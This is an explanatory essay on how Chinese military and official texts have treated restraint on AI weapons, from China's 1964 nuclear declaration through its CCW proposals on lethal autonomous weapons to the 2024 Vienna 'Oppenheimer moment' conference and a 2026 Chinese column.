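# Chinese military commentary on whether AI weapons face an "Oppenheimer moment"

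## What the comparison means and who speaks for the Chinese military

An "Oppenheimer moment" is a point at which the makers of a powerful new weapon must decide whether to restrain it before it spreads. The phrase refers to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bomb and later argued for limits on nuclear weapons. Diplomats and campaigners now apply it to weapons that use artificial intelligence (AI), most prominently at a conference in Vienna in 2024. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), answer to the Communist Party and are building AI into their weapons and command systems. Do Chinese military writers think AI weapons call for the kind of restraint some scientists sought for the atomic bomb?

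Chinese officers and scholars often argue about restraint without mentioning Oppenheimer, though they sometimes draw a nuclear comparison. Reading them fairly requires some knowledge of what restraint meant in the 1940s and of how much authority a given Chinese text carries.

### What happened in the 1940s

American scientists detonated the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in the Trinity test. In early August, American aircraft dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Oppenheimer had supported using the bomb against Japan, but within months he was describing it as a break in history. In a February 1946 speech, quoted in an essay from West Point's Modern War Institute, he said that the bomb "made the prospect of future war unendurable".

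That year the United States proposed that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous step in atomic energy, from uranium mines to reactors. Oppenheimer did much of the work on the original plan. In June the financier Bernard Baruch took a stricter version to the United Nations, with penalties that no great power could veto. The plan failed largely because Washington would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, while Moscow wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first. The talks were deadlocked by the end of the year, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

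The Soviet test led the US Atomic Energy Commission to review its whole programme. One proposal was a hydrogen bomb, the "Super", that could obliterate 100 square miles or more, according to a commission memorandum in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. The commission asked its General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to begin an all-out effort to build it.

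No member supported the idea. Six of the eight who signed, including Oppenheimer, wanted an unconditional commitment against the weapon and wrote that it "should never be produced". The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" but proposed that the United States invite other nations to join it in a pledge. They thought such a pledge could work even without a means of enforcement, because instruments would probably detect a rival's test.

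In the same report, the committee asked for studies on expanding the production of bomb material and for "an intensification of efforts to make atomic weapons available for tactical purposes", so it was not recommending disarmament. The majority was willing to give up the hydrogen bomb partly because the United States would keep its large stock of atomic bombs, which the majority argued would be an adequate answer to a Soviet hydrogen bomb.

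Oppenheimer described the advice somewhat inconsistently at his security hearing in 1954. When a lawyer asked whether the majority had opposed only a crash programme, he replied, "No. It opposed the program." But in the same testimony, which Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reproduces, he said the committee had made clear to the commission that its opposition could not be unqualified and permanent. President Truman had overruled the committee in January 1950, and work by the physicist Edward Teller in 1951 had shown that a hydrogen bomb was feasible. Oppenheimer then dropped his opposition, largely because he thought the Soviet Union would build one anyway, according to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*. The United States tested a hydrogen device in 1952. The Soviet Union had a hydrogen bomb by 1955, and China had one by 1967.

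### Three meanings of restraint

People who invoke this history can mean different things by it. Some mean a scientist's personal remorse. Oppenheimer said in 1947 that physicists had "known sin", and people have seen him as a regretful inventor ever since. Remorse can move public opinion, but it doesn't commit governments to anything, so a Chinese officer who expresses admiration for Oppenheimer's conscience is not thereby endorsing a treaty.

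Others mean an agreement that states reach before a weapon spreads, which was the aim in 1946 and again in the pledge that Fermi and Rabi wanted. Such an agreement requires states to give up a weapon while they still hope to gain from it, and it usually needs some way of catching cheats. In 1949 weather aircraft with paper filters picked up radioactive traces of the Soviet test. The Modern War Institute essay, which is about superintelligent AI rather than weapons in particular, points out that no such filter would reveal a rival's breakthrough in AI. The Manhattan Project was also a closed state enterprise, whereas private companies and open-source developers now do much of the work on AI. These differences weaken the comparison most in the case for an early agreement, where campaigners rely on it most.

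Restraint can also mean limiting how weapons are used while continuing to build them. China's 1964 pledge never to use nuclear weapons first is one example. Another is the commitment to human control over nuclear decisions, which, as the Modern War Institute notes, both the United States and China have made more than once. When a Chinese writer insists on human control of AI weapons, it is therefore weak evidence that the writer wants fewer of them.

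### Who speaks, and with what authority

PLA Daily (解放军报) is the main military newspaper and the organ of the Central Military Commission, the Party body under Xi Jinping that commands the armed forces. According to State Media Monitor's *People's Liberation Army Daily* (2026), the newspaper has no independent board or outside editorial regulator, and the military controls the careers of its staff. In a December 2025 letter, Xi instructed it to keep to the correct political direction. Everything it prints has passed political review, but it ran more than 2,600 editorials, commentaries and theoretical articles in 2025, and the leadership has clearly not adopted every argument in them as policy.

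Chinese military texts fall into a rough order of authority:

| Type of text | Whose view it gives |
|---|---|
| Speeches and orders from Xi and the Central Military Commission | The leadership |
| Defence white papers, defence ministry statements and, lower down, spokespeople's answers | The official position, largely for foreign audiences |
| PLA Daily editorials and "commentator" articles | The newspaper as an institution |
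| Strategy textbooks from the main military academies | Senior theorists, for the teaching of officers |
| Signed articles in PLA Daily and military journals | The author, within limits that editors allow |
| Interviews with officers and experts in *Global Times* | The speaker, for a mass audience |

No single guide sets out this whole order. The upper part follows Paul Godwin and Alice Miller, two American specialists who ranked Chinese statements in 2013 for the series China Strategic Perspectives. They were studying how Beijing warns its rivals before it uses force. In their scheme, only *People's Daily* carries authoritative newspaper commentary on international crises, because its editorials and commentator articles give the view of the Party's Central Committee. The equivalent pieces in *PLA Daily* rank a step or more lower. Godwin and Miller do not count signed articles in *People's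 Daily* as authoritative. They do not discuss signed articles in *PLA Daily*, but it seems reasonable to treat them the same way.

The closest parallel for judging remarks by defence ministry spokespeople is the foreign ministry, where a spokesperson's remark at a press briefing is official but carries the least authority, well below a formal ministry statement. The defence ministry does not command troops, and much of its public work is directed abroad. Exovera's *Analysis of the PRC's MND Websites* (2025) quotes the ministry's description of its website, which includes the aim of presenting the military as "a mighty, civilized and peaceful force". Its spokespeople are therefore likely to stress restraint. The military news centre that includes PLA Daily also runs the ministry's website, where officers' articles from the newspaper sometimes appear. Publication there does not make those articles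 ministry policy.

Three academic institutions supply many of the writers. The Academy of Military Sciences develops doctrine and advises the Central Military Commission, National Defense University trains senior commanders, and the National University of Defense Technology focuses on science and engineering. The first two have issued six editions of a textbook, the *Science of Military Strategy*, which *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies* (Morris, 2026) treats as the benchmark for Chinese strategic thought. Morris ranks other textbooks from the three institutions' presses lower but still finds them helpful. According to *Observations on PLA Studies* (Mattis, 2015), books with chief editors and an editorial committee tend to carry more weight than books by named individuals, because the relevant departments will have coordinated the text.

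A signed theory article commits only its author, whereas a white paper or ministry statement commits the institution that issues it, and foreign governments can hold China to the wording. The author can raise a question without answering it, or recommend something the PLA does not do. Mattis observes that armed forces need to discuss equipment and tactics openly among professionals, and that most of this discussion is "just opinions, not statements of PLA intentions". He adds that Chinese authors often fail to separate the capabilities the PLA has from those it wants, and that some texts are meant to deter an enemy or rouse the public.

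The debate over mission command shows that a signed article can be far from policy. Mission command means telling junior officers what to achieve and letting them decide how. In 2022 four officers explored the idea in *China Military Science*, the journal of the Academy of Military Sciences and one of the most respected outlets for Chinese military theory. Yet RAND (2026) judges that the idea conflicts with Beijing's strong preference for centralised political control, and expects the PLA to adopt it only unevenly. Proposals in signed articles for caution or speed on AI weapons could likewise be adopted only unevenly.

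The rule about signatures has an exception, because some bylines that look like personal names are pen names for an institution. *The Chinese Communist Party's Use of Homophonous Pen Names* (Gitter and Fang, 2018) shows that the Party uses them to publish authoritative commentary. The best known is "Zhong Sheng" in *People's Daily*, which sounds like a shortened form of "voice of China". Individual writers may also be losing room to make their own arguments. New regulations strengthen top-level direction of military theory, and the Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare* reports that they are partly a response to complaints about researchers who set their own agendas.

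*Global Times*, a nationalist tabloid from the *People's Daily* group, is less authoritative than *People's Daily* itself. It regularly quotes military experts, some of them retired officers. Some scholars of Chinese strategy disregard such popular commentary unless the author is a noted expert or an active-duty officer. An interview in the tabloid can still show which arguments editors consider suitable for a wide readership.

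The lower-ranking texts in the table are worth reading too, because they contain most of the reasoning. High-level statements tend to be general, and critics can dismiss them as "cheap talk". That risk is one reason CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied 58 journal articles that officers, engineers and academics wrote about AI between 2016 and 2020. Lower-ranking texts are also getting harder to obtain. Morris reports that *China Military Science* appears to have closed to the public, that the navy and air force newspapers are no longer accessible, and that rules of February 2025 restrict military information online. PLA Daily remains open, so it now makes up more of the evidence than its rank alone would justify.

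### Four terms in the debate

**Intelligentization** (智能化) is the PLA's word for building AI into weapons, command and operations. It follows "mechanization", which brought engines and armour, and "informatization", which brought networks and digital data. In one example of future air combat, which The Washington Times (2026) takes from a report by the Chinese military author Chai Shan, a crewed fighter goes into battle with a formation of drones that carry sensors for it. Intelligentization is a practical programme as well as a theory. RAND (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from journals with PLA ties and connects the AI drive to the goal of matching or surpassing the US military by mid-century. Sources disagree on how far doctrine has changed. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, reads the 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* as making AI-enabled war the dominant model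 of future conflict, but Morris finds that the edition mostly repeats earlier thinking.

An **autonomous weapon** selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Israel's Harpy, an old and simple example, circles over an area until it picks up the signal of an enemy radar, then dives into the radar. A drone that a pilot steers onto a target by video is not autonomous in this sense, however advanced its electronics. Governments still disagree about the definition, and much of the argument over a treaty depends on it.

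A **decision-support system** analyses data and proposes targets or plans, while a person formally decides. Such software might compare satellite pictures, mark a likely missile launcher and list three ways to strike it, leaving an officer to choose. The PLA is seeking to buy tools in this field. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of its requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 related to command, surveillance and targeting. A ban on autonomous weapons alone would not cover these systems.

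**Human control** is the requirement that people keep the decision to use force and can stop a weapon. In the simplest case, an operator sees the target, has time to check it and can call off the attack. PLA Daily articles usually describe human control in terms of command. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) summarizes their position as allowing machines to sort data and draft options while the human commander keeps final authority and responsibility. This does not specify how much time or information the commander must have, so an officer who approves a machine's list of targets in a few seconds still has final authority. The Stanford scholar Herbert Lin, whom the Modern War Institute essay cites, finds the same vagueness in many governments' promises to keep humans "in the loop". For nuclear weapons, it is often unclear whether the promise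 covers the software that assesses early warnings of an attack or recommends targets.

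## 1964 to 2022: From China's nuclear declaration to its first positions on AI weapons

China made its oldest pledge to restrain a weapon on 16 October 1964, the day it first tested an atomic bomb. The Government of the People's Republic of China (1964) announced the 15:00 test in a statement that also promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons and asked all countries to abolish them. Half a century later, China took a similar approach at the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Its diplomats proposed a ban on using certain autonomous weapons while its armed forces continued to develop autonomy.

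### The reasoning of the 1964 statement

Premier Zhou Enlai began drafting the statement on 11 October. According to a book extract in ThePrint, he gathered officials from the foreign ministry and the military's General Staff, then worked with the editor of *People's Daily*, a deputy foreign minister and a deputy director of the propaganda department. On 14 October he sent the draft to Mao Zedong and other top leaders for approval. Few Chinese texts on restraint carry as much authority. The choice of drafters suggests that the leadership cared a good deal about how the public would read it, both in China and abroad.

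China's 1964 declaration called for the abolition of nuclear weapons, although China had just built one. It defended the Chinese bomb as a way to break the nuclear monopoly. American submarines were carrying nuclear missiles through the Taiwan Strait, it said, and Washington could blackmail countries that had no bomb: "They have it and you don't, and so they are very haughty." Once the opponents of the United States had the bomb too, the declaration argued, such threats would lose much of their effect and a complete ban would become more likely.

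The same reasoning explains why Beijing rejected the July 1963 treaty in which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban all nuclear tests except those underground. The Chinese government called the treaty "a big fraud". The three powers had already tested in the open air, and the United States had since carried out several dozen underground tests, while a newcomer that signed would have had to develop its weapons without open-air tests. China was objecting to a limit that would preserve the advantage of the countries already ahead.

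This argument is persuasive about why a weaker state refuses to be bound first, but much less so as a way to abolish nuclear weapons. Although a rival's bomb may make nuclear threats less useful, it also gives each side a reason to keep its own. None of the three powers the statement attacked has since given up its weapons.

China immediately pledged not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances". It also proposed a summit of all the world's governments, where the nuclear powers and countries about to join them would begin by promising not to use the weapons at all. The New Zealand newspaper *Press*, in *Appeal by China* (1964), reported that Zhou sent the proposal to heads of government the day after the test. The summit never took place, but Beijing repeated its no-first-use pledge in its arms control white paper of November 2025.

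Fermi and Rabi had wanted their pledge on the hydrogen bomb before anyone had built one. The Chinese government argued the reverse, that the weaker side had to get the bomb before the stronger side would agree to abolish it. Nobody in Beijing was writing about an "Oppenheimer moment" in 1964, but a country that reasons this way will tend to see a last chance to stop a weapon from spreading as an opportunity for other countries to keep it behind.

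### A ban on use only

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts specific weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Members decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a new protocol. In December 2016, China supported a legally binding protocol and urged caution to prevent harm to civilians, according to the policy database AGORA's summary of *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference*.

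China's position was less clear by April 2018, when 84 countries attended a meeting of the convention's Group of Governmental Experts, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2018). A few days earlier, China had circulated a position paper that did not repeat its support for a binding agreement. In the paper, China asked only for "full consideration of the applicability of general legal norms", as Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the PLA, pointed out in Lawfare. Then on 13 April, the Chinese delegation announced that it wanted to negotiate a protocol "to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons systems".

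China's delegation proposed banning only the use of lethal autonomous weapons. Campaigners in the room recorded that it "stressed that [the ban] is limited to use only", a remark Kania quotes in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), the CNAS version of her article. Under such a ban, a state could design, test and stockpile the weapons, and other governments might learn of a violation only after an attack. On the day of the announcement, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms, which was compatible with the proposal because the delegation had left development out of it.

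The call for a ban also came from a lower level of the system than the push for military AI. In autumn 2017, Xi Jinping himself told the Party Congress to "accelerate the development of military intelligentization". Six months later, a Chinese delegation in Geneva called for the ban. It remained an official Chinese position, and in October 2019 China's delegation at the UN General Assembly said that a legally binding instrument was necessary "to prevent automated killing by machines". Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, pairs this statement with a warning a month later from the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones to the Middle East that they advertised as fully autonomous.

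### The five criteria

The Chinese proposal depends on what counts as a fully autonomous lethal weapon. China's April 2018 position paper defined lethal autonomous weapons in general by five characteristics. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, which the UN issued on 9 August 2022, used almost the same list to define a smaller class of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. China accepted in that paper that other autonomous weapons existed and needed regulation.

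The legal effect depends on whether a weapon must have all five characteristics, and the 2022 text is fairly clear that it must. China wrote that the international community could work towards a legal instrument to prohibit systems "with all of the five characteristics", and it proposed no prohibition for weapons with fewer.

A loitering munition, such as Israel's Harpy, circles in search of a target. In a hypothetical case, an operator launches one to look for air-defence vehicles. Its software recognises a vehicle and starts the attack without human approval, but the operator can call it off by radio at any point before impact. The engineers finalised the software before launch, so it learns nothing in flight.

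| Criterion | China's wording in 2022 | Does the munition meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | "sufficient lethal payload (charge) and means" | Yes. It carries a warhead. |
| Autonomy | "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process of executing a task" | Probably not, because the operator can intervene throughout. It might if nobody is watching. |
| No termination | "once started, there is no way to terminate the operation" | No. It has an abort switch. |
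| Indiscriminate killing | Kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets" | No. It searches for one type of vehicle. |
| Evolution | Learns by itself and expands its capabilities "in a degree exceeding human expectations" | No. Its software is fixed. |

The munition meets only one criterion, or arguably two, so the ban doesn't cover it. It is still an autonomous weapon in the ordinary sense, which is close to the US Defense Department's definition.

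Without an abort switch or a radio link, the munition would meet three criteria and remain outside the proposed ban. If its designers also programmed it to attack anything that moves, it would meet four and clearly violate the existing law of war. The ban would still not cover it unless it also taught itself new abilities on the battlefield.

The original munition has a switch, so it probably belongs in the "acceptable" category that China created in 2022. Weapons in this category may be highly autonomous, but they must comply with international humanitarian law, and people must always control them and be able to suspend them "at any time". Jamming is routine in modern war, and if an enemy jams the radio link, the operator can no longer suspend the attack. The munition then stops meeting the test for an acceptable weapon without becoming an unacceptable one, and China's paper has no category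 for it.

China's wording can be read more generously. China wrote that the characteristics "should include but not limited to" the five, and that weapons with all of them "clearly" have anti-human characteristics. The five may therefore identify the obvious cases and leave doubtful ones for later talks. China also encouraged more specific criteria for judging autonomy and evolution. But its diplomats did not rule out exempting a weapon that lacks one of the five.

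### The charge that the definition is empty

Kania criticizes the 2018 definition as "convoluted enough to exclude" the weapons that most armed forces, including the PLA, are developing. Taking its criteria in turn, she argues that no military appears to want a weapon that its own operators cannot stop. A weapon that kills without regard to its target would already violate the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians, so a new ban would add little to existing law. And an enemy could manipulate a weapon that kept learning during combat by feeding it misleading experience.

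The PLA's own vocabulary supports her. As early as 2011, its official dictionary defined an "AI weapon" as one that uses AI "to pursue, distinguish, and destroy enemy targets automatically". The loitering munition described above fits that definition. The definition covers weapons the PLA might want, and is broader than the one Chinese diplomats offered in 2018 for weapons they would ban. Kania adds that Chinese military scientists write more often of "AI weapons" or "intelligentized weapons" than of "autonomous weapons", the term used in Geneva. A PLA engineer could therefore write at length about automatic targeting without addressing the weapons the diplomats were discussing.

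The text shows how narrow the definition is, but China's reasons for choosing it are harder to establish. Kania believes that Beijing wanted to appear to side with the movement for a ban while keeping its options open, and she connects this with "legal warfare" (法律战), the use of law to constrain adversaries while avoiding constraint oneself. Ellis (2026) reaches a related conclusion in *Silver Tongued*, a master's thesis at a university in Taiwan. After coding 15 Chinese documents for international audiences and 16 for domestic ones line by line, Ellis argues that Beijing tailors its language to the audience as a deliberate hedge. The difference in language is evidence of a coordinated strategy but doesn't prove one, because diplomats and officers work for institutions with different jobs, and their texts would differ even without coordination.

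*China's position on autonomous weapons*, an online essay, is milder, calling the definition "somewhat narrow" and crediting China for continuing to endorse a binding instrument. The United States and other major powers were hardly pressing for tighter limits. Kania herself writes that the major militaries were unwilling to accept any serious constraint on development, which makes China's narrow offer look less exceptional.

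### China's answer in 2021 and 2022

On 13 December 2021 China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, presented a position paper on regulating military uses of AI to a review conference of the same convention. The paper covered military AI in general, not only autonomous weapons. *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨* (Zhu Rongsheng 2021), a Tsinghua University report on the militarization of AI and possible US–Chinese cooperation, describes the position paper as proposals for keeping international stability in an age of intelligent machines. Zhu places it among several policies that appeared within weeks of each other. NATO adopted its first AI strategy in October, and a US Defense Department unit issued guidelines on responsible AI in November. He also notes that the department's spending on AI rose from about $600 million in the 2016 fiscal year to $927 million in 2020.

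Four days after Li's presentation, *Global Times* published an article by Kong Jun under a headline that Ellis translates as saying China "has taken action" to regulate military AI. The action was a non-binding proposal. The Next Web, in *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons*, objected that the position paper made "absolutely no mention" of restricting machines that choose their own targets and fire on them. The article also said that neither China nor the United States had any rules on such weapons, but US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 already governed how the department developed and used them. In 2020, Kania knew of no Chinese equivalent.

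China has kept citing the 2021 paper. In a document for the convention's members, the People's Republic of China (2025) listed it as evidence of a "responsible and constructive approach". The document also repeated that military AI should serve peace, comply with humanitarian law and keep unintended casualties low.

The working paper of August 2022 comes closest to answering the critics, though it names none of them. In it, China defends a narrow definition by arguing that the convention was never meant to prohibit all conventional weapons, so discussions should concentrate on machines that kill. A reconnaissance drone, it says, may be highly autonomous without raising humanitarian concerns, because its autonomy plays no part in an attack. China also argues that because the underlying technology has civilian uses too, a wider discussion would bring more disagreement and be less likely to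 produce a result.

The argument most relevant to real weapons concerns the "killing chain", the sequence from observing a target to acting against it. China argues in the working paper that a weapon which automates some of these steps will not necessarily strike indiscriminately, so a general ban could damage countries' "legitimate defense capabilities" and even their right to use the technology peacefully. This is a fair objection to a sweeping ban. A ship's defensive gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles is autonomous in the ordinary sense, and few governments would give it up. But the objection does not answer the critics, who complained that a ban limited to weapons with all five features would cover almost nothing. Many definitions are possible between that one and a definition that includes every weapon with an automated step.

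In 2022, China shifted its position and accepted that weapons outside the ban needed rules. It asked for human involvement throughout a weapon's life cycle, training for the people who build and operate it, and "self-restraint on research and development activities". Its 2018 position had not covered development. However, China wanted countries to choose their measures "based on their own national situation", and it suggested that they write ethical norms first. A government could meet those terms without showing anyone its weapons or changing its plans.

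China proposed modelling the ban on the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. The precedent suits people who hope for an early agreement, because governments acted before the weapon had spread through their armies. It also suits China's original preference, because it forbids states to use or transfer lasers designed to cause permanent blindness but does not forbid making them.

### What Chinese specialists were writing

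Military scholars were discussing the underlying moral question in this period, sometimes through foreign books. In *自主武器如何变革未来战争* ("How autonomous weapons will change future war"), Zhu Qichao and Long Kun (2019) reviewed *Army of None* by the American analyst Paul Scharre. Zhu headed an institute for military strategy at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, and Long was a master's student there. They wrote that the book's central question was whether people should let machines make life-and-death decisions in battle. They also summarized Scharre's explanation of why arms control had stalled, and recommended the book but said his position had limitations. The review shows that the subject could be discussed at a leading military university, but it is weaker evidence of what the reviewers themselves wanted.

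The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, which is outside the armed forces, made a fuller argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Military Implications* (2019), published in English through the Stanley Center, an American foundation. The paper relies heavily on military newspapers to describe what AI offers an army. It cites *PLA Daily* for the claim that AI weapons would be cheaper, hardier and able to fight in any weather. It cites another military newspaper for an account of a simulated air battle in 2016, in which a program defeated a human pilot partly because it could react 250 times faster. The association expected speed to push people out of some kinds of fighting, and wrote that battles between autonomous systems "might be the only way out" once hypersonic weapons and swarms arrived.

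The association was pessimistic about restraint. It noted that people often compare military AI to electricity and concluded that, as with electricity, no country could be banned from using it. It thought an "algorithm race" might follow the pattern of the nuclear arms race between Washington and Moscow, but that an agreement to control algorithms was unlikely, given relations between the major powers. It cited the British scholar Kenneth Payne for some of the reasons: AI weapons would offer large advantages, and states would struggle to define the technology or check that others were complying.

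The electricity comparison has limits. Nobody could ban electricity, but governments do ban particular devices that run on it, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would concern devices. The association seems to have recognised this, because in the same paper it called a legal framework for military AI "urgently needed". It asked, for example, whether a commander should have to activate a machine just because it responds faster than a person, and how to tell whether an attack is imminent. It also expected law to come late, after the technology and then the norms, "as with nuclear weapons and many other military technologies", whereas people who speak of an Oppenheimer moment hope for roughly the opposite order.

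In *PLA Daily*, Tan Bo and Xia Hao directly addressed how beneficial or harmful the military use of AI is, in an article titled "AI技术在军事领域的运用到底利弊几何，答案还要看人类自己的选择". According to the headline, the answer "depends on the choices humans make", in Ellis's translation. The article probably dates from 2021, because its address on the military's news site, 81.cn, is in a folder for that year's special topics.

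The headline puts responsibility on people without condemning AI weapons, which leaves room for both a treaty and a well-run programme of armament. It uses the broadest term, 人类 (humankind), and does not specify whether scientists, commanders or governments should choose. Who chooses matters a great deal in a Party army. *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, a study of the Chinese domestic debate, finds that the debate's defining principles include Party-led human control and a preference for each sovereign state setting its own ethics. If Tan and Xia share that view, the choice belongs to the military's political leaders, and an engineer's private conscience has little part in it.

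The idea that people matter more than machines is much older than AI. In 1964 the Chinese government repeated Mao's remark that the atom bomb was a "paper tiger" and wrote that the people, "and not any weapon", decide the outcome of a war. It ended by predicting that humans, who had created nuclear weapons, would eliminate them. This confidence can support a ban, but it can also make a dangerous weapon seem safe to own.

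### 1964 and 2018 compared

The connection between the 1964 nuclear declaration and the 2018 proposal is an inference from the texts. Kania explains the later position as legal warfare, and Chinese diplomats took the laser protocol as their model in 2022 without mentioning the 1964 pledge. Still, the two closely resemble each other. Both times, China endorsed a prohibition in principle, asked for promises about use before any limit on building, and showed its own progress with the weapon on the same day. China's 2022 warning that broad prohibitions would weaken countries' legitimate defences also resembles its complaint about the test ban treaty.

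China accepted an immediate limit on its own weapons in 1964 but not in 2018. The no-first-use pledge covered every nuclear weapon in every circumstance. The ban on autonomous weapons would begin only if all the members of the convention agreed to it, and it would apply only to a type of weapon that no army seems to want. China made no unilateral promise about what the PLA would do in the meantime.

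When China made its argument about monopoly in 1964, it had conducted only one nuclear test. By 2020 it led the world in exports of one major class of military drone, according to Kania, and no rival had a monopoly on autonomous weapons for it to break. But China still feared falling behind. Its 2019 defence white paper warned of "technology surprise" and a growing "technological generation gap", and its strategists commonly described the United States as the "powerful adversary". A military that thinks it is behind has a reason to postpone limits, even if it is ahead in some areas.

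The PLA also wrote the no-first-use pledge into its own doctrine. A 1996 text on strategy for the missile force mentions it eighteen times, according to the extract in ThePrint. Two years after the Geneva proposal, Kania could find no public PLA policy on testing autonomous weapons.

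## 2023 to 2024: The phrase "Oppenheimer moment" and its use in China

Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* was released in July 2023, during a public argument about the dangers of AI. While promoting it, Nolan said that leading AI researchers were calling the present their own "Oppenheimer moment". In April 2024 Austria's foreign minister applied the phrase to autonomous weapons at a conference in Vienna, which a Chinese delegation attended. But examples of the phrase in Chinese are hard to find, and the clearest one comes from a civilian columnist who considers it ridiculous.

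### From the film to Vienna

Viewers can draw opposite lessons from the film. *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (Torenberg, 2026) retells a scene in which Oppenheimer tells President Truman that he feels he has blood on his hands. Truman waves a handkerchief at him and replies that people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki care who dropped the bomb, not who built it. A viewer who sides with Oppenheimer may want today's engineers to speak up before they hand over their work, while one who sides with Truman will think that responsibility belongs to the government that gives the order. PLA Daily's articles on human control are closer to Truman's view because they stress the commander's authority.

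People who want more AI weapons also tell the Oppenheimer story. OODA Loop's *American tech companies need to help build AI weaponry*, a digest of an essay, begins at the Trinity test, with Oppenheimer wondering whether such destructive power might bring a lasting peace. By July 2024 both diplomats and arms manufacturers were using the phrase, according to Semafor's *AI weapons are revolutionizing warfare, propelling it into ‘uncharted territory’* (2024), so its use no longer showed whether a speaker wanted a treaty or an arms programme.

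At the conference "Humanity at the Crossroads", held in Vienna on 29 and 30 April 2024, the phrase was used to call for a treaty. Austria later told the United Nations that more than 1,000 people had taken part, including delegates from 144 states, and that it was the largest gathering yet on the subject. The Austrian foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, told the conference: "This is the Oppenheimer moment of our generation." Klare (2024), in *Strong Support at Conference for 'Killer Robot' Regulation*, quotes his warning that "the preventative window for such action is closing" and his complaint that politics was lagging behind the technology.

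Ethik und Militär's *Autonomous weapons systems* reports that Austria's disarmament director, Alexander Kmentt, read out the chair's summary at the end of the Vienna conference. The summary also uses the phrase "Oppenheimer moment", and AFP's *Vienna conference urges regulation of AI weapons* (2024) quotes the warning that "geopolitical tensions" could lead a scientific breakthrough "down a very dangerous path". The summary found "strong convergence" on prohibiting autonomous weapons that cannot be used in accordance with international law or are ethically unacceptable, and on regulating all others. In the last line, which RUSI's *The Way Forward on Autonomous Weapons after the Vienna Conference* quotes, the chair promised to work "with urgency" for an international legal instrument.

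China's 2022 working paper had also proposed two classes, but with a far narrower ban. The Austrian rule would prohibit a loitering munition that attacks anything that moves, but the Chinese ban would not cover the same munition if it lacked any one of the five criteria. The summary was the chair's own text. Governments did not negotiate it, and attending did not commit them to anything in it.

Kmentt, who organized the conference, had doubts about the nuclear model and was less attached to the comparison than his minister's speech suggested. In an interview reported in *AI takes center stage in target selection and strikes* (Tirone, 2024), he said that "a classical approach to arms control doesn't work", because the problem was a mix of technologies with civilian and military uses rather than a single weapon. He suggested that governments might have to manage for now with export controls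 and existing humanitarian law.

Tirone's article mentions Lavender, a much-discussed Israeli program that, according to +972 Magazine, helped select people in Gaza for assassination. Israel disputed the story. As the magazine described it, Lavender was a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon, since it produced names and people ordered the strikes. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover it, so the "moment" in Vienna concerned only part of what alarmed people about AI in war.

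### China's part in the conference

Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems* lists a Chinese delegate among some sixty speakers in the general discussion. Fan Yang, who teaches international law at Xiamen University, sat on the panel about human dignity and the ethics of algorithms. Another panel included the British scholar Kenneth Payne. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association had cited his pessimism about controlling military AI in 2019. None of the listed panellists was a PLA officer.

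RUSI, a British defence think tank, places China among the "conservative" states, alongside India and the United States. It uses the term for governments that wanted milder measures or a slower pace, unlike Russia, which resisted almost any new measure. Klare names twelve countries that favoured negotiating a treaty, including Pakistan, Brazil and Germany, and seven that preferred to keep the subject in the CCW, including the United States and Japan. China is on neither list, but that October its diplomats told the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, that the CCW was the right place for the discussion, a view the United States shared.

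### The phrase in Chinese

Eight searches of the general web and recent news for Oppenheimer and AI found only one Chinese text that uses the phrase "Oppenheimer moment" (奥本海默时刻). The searches did not cover the archives of PLA Daily, China Military Online, the defence ministry, Xinhua or *Global Times*, so they cannot show that Chinese military writers avoid the phrase.

*AI的“奥本海默时刻”？* (Zhou Deyu, 2026) is a column published by the commentary website Guancha on 6 September 2026. Zhou is a civilian columnist, and his subject is mainly American AI companies. The column's full title, which adapts Marx, calls AI's Oppenheimer moment a tragedy the first time and a farce the second. Zhou had just rewatched the film *Oppenheimer* and thought it fitted 2026 better than 2023. He writes that if AI replaces nuclear weapons and the Trump administration replaces McCarthyism, the film becomes a story about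 the present.

Zhou mainly argues that machines depend on industry. The United States beat Germany to the bomb because it could supply laboratories, materials and factories that Germany could not. The most advanced weapons did not decide the war either, and the Nazis kept hoping for "wonder weapons" while they ran out of ordinary ones. Zhou applies this argument to the American campaign against Iran in 2026. He thinks the AI advantage Washington advertised was mostly heavy bombing, and that AI could not supply missing ammunition or give soldiers morale. He also doubts that the United States could repeat the Manhattan Project, because it is no longer the leading industrial country. He adds that everyone knows which country could, plainly meaning China.

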